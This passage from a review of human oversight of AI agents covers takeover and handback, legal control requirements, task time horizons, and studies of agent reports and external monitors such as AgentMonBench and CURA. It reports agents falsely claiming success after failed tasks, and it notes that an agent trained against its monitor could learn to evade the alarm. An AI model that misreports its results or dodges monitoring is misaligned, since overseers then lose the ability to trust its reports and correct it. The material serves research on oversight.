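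Fewer interruptions could explain much of the rest. People rated the new agent 5.25 out of 7, and the old one 4.05, on whether they had finished faster than they would have alone. The predictors missed many interventions in testing, so it isn't clear that good timing was responsible. Comparing the new agent with one that asked just as rarely, but at random moments, would help settle this.

### Handing control back

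*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists 12 kinds of failure, but none covers an agent that goes wrong after the user hands control back. The closest is an error that nobody notices before it affects later actions. Failures after control is handed back may be missing partly because public reports rarely describe an interaction step by step.

In the file example, the user has renamed the archive folder and moved 12 contracts out of it. An agent that continues with its old plan might create a new "Archive" folder for the remaining 80 files, splitting the archive between two folders. It might also find the 12 contracts back in the project folder, treat this as a failed move and archive them again.

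In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent that works in Figma, a design program, where the user can watch and edit the same page. Ten professional designers who tried it could see from the agent's progress where they wanted to help. But the agent didn't distinguish their edits from its own, and it sometimes misread or reversed them. Designers who experienced this stopped stepping in while the agent was working.

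The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, which checks for changes the user made while it was inactive and, during a run, records the user's edits separately from its own. It revises its plan only when those edits conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction.

Twelve other designers used Cleo for 255 requests. The table shows what they did while it worked, and one request can appear in several rows:

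| What the designer did | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Gave it new instructions | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

When designers worked alongside Cleo, there was often no clear moment of takeover or handback. Some finished a part that Cleo hadn't started yet, or changed one element to show how they wanted the others to look. Designers tended to stop the agent when they weren't sure how to correct it, or when they thought it couldn't do the task at all. Better ways to correct an agent might therefore reduce how often designers stop it.

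The two studies used different designers and tasks, so they can't show how much Cleo's tracking reduced misread edits. Mistakes in design work are also easy to spot and fix, since a designer can see a misplaced button and move it back. In a folder of 640 files, a user might not notice that the agent had archived a contract again.

For files, a program could do much of the tracking without a language model. It could save a list of the files when the user takes over and compare it with the folder when the user hands control back. This would show the 12 moved contracts and the new folder name, but not why the user made those changes. If three more contracts are among the 80 remaining files, the user probably wants those left alone too. Before it resumes, the agent should state its interpretation: "You moved 12 contracts back. I'll leave the other three where they are and put the rest in Archive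 2026."

The agent also has to look at the screen again before it acts. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes an agent that chose a cyan square in a colour-matching game. It took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and by then the squares had moved, so the click would have landed on an orange one. A monitoring program noticed the change and cancelled the click. A click could also land on the wrong target after a handback if the agent chose it before the user took over. The system should therefore discard any action still waiting from before the pause.

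### Controls as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An agent that tidies a folder is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises the Act as requiring that the people overseeing such a system be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, intervene, and override or reverse what it does. The paper objects that rules of this kind give little attention to whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

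Feng and colleagues propose regulating the interface itself, just as several countries already require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Developers have commercial reasons to offer pause and takeover buttons because the buttons make agents easier to use. A legal requirement would keep developers from removing them later for convenience or under market pressure.

The rule would have to cover both whether the button exists and what it does. Feng and colleagues suggest that organisations that already test AI systems for safety could check this. For a file agent, a tester could press "Stop" at random moments and count how many files change afterwards. The tester could also move a few files during a pause, hand control back and see whether the agent leaves them where the tester put them.

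## Reporting on long runs that nobody watched

Pause and takeover buttons, like legible actions, help only while someone is watching. Someone who gives an agent a job in the evening and comes back the next morning has to work out from the results and a report how the agent understood the job.

### How much work happens unwatched

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, expresses their ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. On METR's mostly software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

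An agent may finish a 27-hour task in much less than 27 hours, but the amount of work matters more to the returning user, who has missed more than three working days of decisions. Users would also like to know how long a job they can leave to an agent with 99% confidence that it will succeed, not 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring this would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It adds that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

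The exact lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

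Everyday work also seems harder than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A user who relies on the benchmark figures may therefore leave an agent alone with jobs it can't do reliably.

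### What the user needs to know afterwards

Once an agent has finished, readable intent means that the user can tell which choices it made for them, what evidence it used and what they can still change. If the agent cleared out the project files overnight, its report might include:

| Choice the agent made | Evidence | What the user can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Counted a file as old if nobody had opened it since last December | "Last opened" dates for all 200 files | Everything, using a saved list of where each file came from |
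| Deleted 35 other files as duplicates | Identical contents in another folder | The files stay in the bin until 4 January |
| Emailed four colleagues about the move | The folder's access list | Nothing, though the user can send a correction |

The summary "Archived 200 old files" would be true but would leave all of this out. A full trace would include it somewhere among hundreds of steps. The last column needs dates because the chance to undo an action can expire while the user is away.

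The agent also made many choices that the user doesn't need to hear about, such as the order in which it moved the files. To write a useful report, the agent has to pick out the choices that matter.

### Finding the choices that matter

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can do this. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, gives a model the role of monitor, which means it reviews software work and points out choices the user should check. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

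- SpecGAP starts with a program and a document describing what it should do. The researchers delete four or five requirements from the document, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the program that the document no longer covers. One deleted requirement might be how to score unanswered questions, which could change which model comes first in a ranking.
- SilentSwap leaves the document alone and changes five behaviours in the program so that they contradict it. The program still passes all its existing tests, so these are silent errors. The researchers wrote a separate test for each change to prove that the behaviour really differs.
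- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the choice that caused it. In one example, the agent's cleanup step risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

FeedbackTrace counts a choice if it had a real effect on the task and the agent could have left it to the user. Sun and colleagues divide these choices into two grades. An agent must disclose a choice that breaks an explicit instruction, changes what the task means, risks a lot of rework or would probably have led the user to decide differently. Choices that are easier to revise but still affect things like scope or cost are merely worth disclosing. In the file example, archiving signed contracts against the user's instructions belongs in the higher grade, while sorting the archive by year might belong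 in the lower one.

The table shows average scores for eight models, calculated from the published results. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each part of the benchmark has its own scoring rules.

| Part | Identifying the choice, original material | Identifying the choice, organised evidence | Locating the evidence, original material | Locating the evidence, organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
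| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

A program produces the "organised evidence" by sorting a session into groups, each of which links a user request to the agent's actions and replies, with references to the original record. The sorting doesn't use a language model, so this step can't invent evidence. The organised evidence helped monitors find the right place in the record more than it helped them understand what the choice meant.

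In FeedbackTrace, monitors did worse on longer sessions. Three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in 42% of the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the latter figure to about 53%. The median session in the longest third had about 86,000 tokens, and a run lasting many hours could produce far more.

All eight models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so they could probably do better with more reasoning. But users can object only to choices they notice, so FeedbackTrace may leave out the choices that are hardest to notice. The planted changes in SilentSwap partly make up for this.

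Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for five research tasks. In one, a check of an online service had passed only because the program reused a saved response. Codex didn't tell the user this without the extra review, but with it reported that nobody had verified the live connection. In the other four tasks, too, Codex reported the main problem only with the extra review. Five chosen cases can't show how often the review would help.

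### When the agent reports success

The simplest report is the agent's own statement that it has finished. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) checked such statements on 361 desktop tasks. The agent, built on qwen3.7-plus, completed 290 tasks and failed 71, counting partial success as failure. It ended 64 of the 71 failures by claiming success. In six others it ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent could declare failure but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model.

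The agent also claimed success in 267 of the 290 runs that did succeed. It made the claim in 92% of successes and 90% of failures, so the claim was almost worthless as evidence. Reading it should have raised a user's estimate of the chance of success only from 80.3% to 80.7%.

The agent's written reasoning was more revealing. During one failed run, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", then reported that the task was done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception. They studied one agent on one benchmark, but the false reports of success in simulated customer service suggest that the problem is wider. A weaker model completed 32% of the same desktop tasks, and 45% of its claims were true, which made its claims a little more informative.

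### An alarm that doesn't ask the agent

Kumar and colleagues' alternative, CURA, is a program that watches the run from outside. It reads the log, which includes the screenshots, actions, timing and reasoning text, but never asks the agent how things are going. At each step it combines six signals into a score, S. They include phrases such as "not working", unusually slow or long steps, and repeated returns to the same screen. A higher score means that the step looks less like one from a successful run. The program then keeps a running total, W:

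W after this step = max(0, W before it + S − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when the running total, W, reaches a threshold, which was about 17 in the main test. If every step scores 1.5, W rises by 1 each time and the alarm goes off at step 17. After a single odd step, ordinary steps, which score around 0, bring W back down.

The researchers set the threshold using successful runs only, so that with 95% confidence the alarm would go off in no more than 10% of successes. It went off in 6.6% of them and in 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before a failed run ended. These rates imply the following comparison with the agent's own report:

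| What the user knows | Runs | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 361 | 20% |
| The agent claimed success | 331 | 19% |
| The alarm went off | About 49 | 61% |
| The alarm stayed silent | About 312 | 13% |

The alarm is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own failure. Much of its information comes from run length, since failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones. A simpler alarm that only counted tokens caught 34% of failures at about the same false-alarm rate.

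CURA works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, but none in document or media-player tasks, where the agent usually failed quickly and without visible trouble. It also can't detect a wrong belief. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that contained mistaken assumptions about style. A file agent that has misread "old" wouldn't set off an alarm either, and only a report of its choices could reveal the mistake.

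During an unwatched run, someone or something must also respond to the alarm. Kumar and colleagues had it call a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. When they reran 70 failed tasks this way, the alarm went off in 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Having Opus 5 plan all 70 from the start also led to 23 successes. Some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

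An agent trained against its monitor could learn to avoid the alarm by keeping its runs short and leaving out telltale phrases. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend never training an agent this way.

### Checking in briefly, and on several agents

Many users look in on a run now and then instead of staying away until it ends. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing for visits of a few seconds. It describes three things a user might do on a visit: set or revise the goal in words ("Delegate"), use a button or other control ("Adjust"), and read the current state ("Check"). The task keeps running between visits, and familiar controls keep their meaning even when the rest of the display changes.

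The Orvlet prototype shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds without use. If the agent needs information, its question appears there and stays until the user reads or dismisses it. Several agents can still ask reasonable questions at the same time. Grouping the questions reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent one.

Jin and colleagues present a design argument and a prototype, Orvlet, not a user study. Their examples include playing music, running a timer and comparing share prices, which a user can check at a glance. A "Done" label beside an overnight file job would be much less informative, especially if it came from the agent. Orvlet does check that music is playing before it shows the result.

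*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system in which several agents work on parts of one job. A coordinating agent turns the request into a hierarchy of goals, which the user can edit before work starts. It assigns the goals to other agents, and a separate verifier tests each result against conditions that a program can check. The user sees progress by goal and can open the individual steps if something looks wrong. In Zhou's travel example, the verifier finds that a flight clashes with an evening show. The system pauses only the affected work and suggests repairs.

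The verifier reports whether each goal has been met, along with a score:

S = hard conditions met / all hard conditions + λ × soft conditions met / all soft conditions

Hard conditions are requirements, soft conditions are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count toward the score. The score alone could mislead. With λ at 1, an agent that meets four of five requirements and every preference scores 1.8, while one that meets all five requirements and half the preferences scores 1.5. If the unmet requirement was "leave signed contracts in place", the user would prefer the second result. An interface should therefore show unmet requirements before any overall score.

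Zhou left user studies of OrchVis for future work. The test of Sidekick's spoken summaries used one agent, and the layouts that help people review a finished run have been tested only in small trials. The case for using these designs on overnight jobs, or with many agents at once, therefore rests mostly on argument.

### Repairing what nobody caught in time

If the user returns after a mistake has taken effect, they can only repair the damage. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how people want an agent to do this. They first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare repair plans and explain their preferences. From the answers, they drew up eight qualities of a good repair:

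- It deals with all the harm.
- It stays focused on the main problem.
- It is likely to work.
- It is quick.
- It keeps the problem from happening again.
- It causes no new harm.
- It tells people what happened.
- It respects the user's choices.

They then collected 1,130 judgments from 230 people, each comparing two plans for the same invented incident. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. Communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in some settings, such as mental health support. For the project files, this suggests offering a button that moves the 12 contracts back rather than one that reverses the whole night's work.

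But when two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only a little better than chance (0.15), so an agent can't assume that its user wants the typical repair. If the damage isn't getting worse, the agent should show the options and wait. If the damage is getting worse, as when a private file is open to the public, the agent could close access first and ask about the rest.

Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent starts from a harmful situation on a real desktop system and has to repair it. They trained a small model on the 1,130 judgments to choose among ten repair plans. About 67% of the time, people preferred the resulting repairs to those Claude Sonnet 4.5 made without this help. These comparisons don't measure how often the agent undid all the harm. The agents were also given the information that something had gone wrong. After an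 unwatched run, someone has to discover that first, and the agent may well report that everything succeeded.

In one BackBench task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who has access to the file, shares it in the right channel and explains the error. That stops further exposure, but anyone who read the spreadsheet still knows what was in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harm is irreversible and that an agent can at best reduce the consequences.

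Undo can also come too late. If the agent archived a spreadsheet and the weekly report that uses it has gone out with blank figures, moving the spreadsheet back won't correct the copies people have received. If a colleague has since created a new version, restoring the old one could overwrite their work. An agent that will run unwatched should therefore record every change as it happens, and wait until the user returns before taking steps that other people or programs will soon build on.
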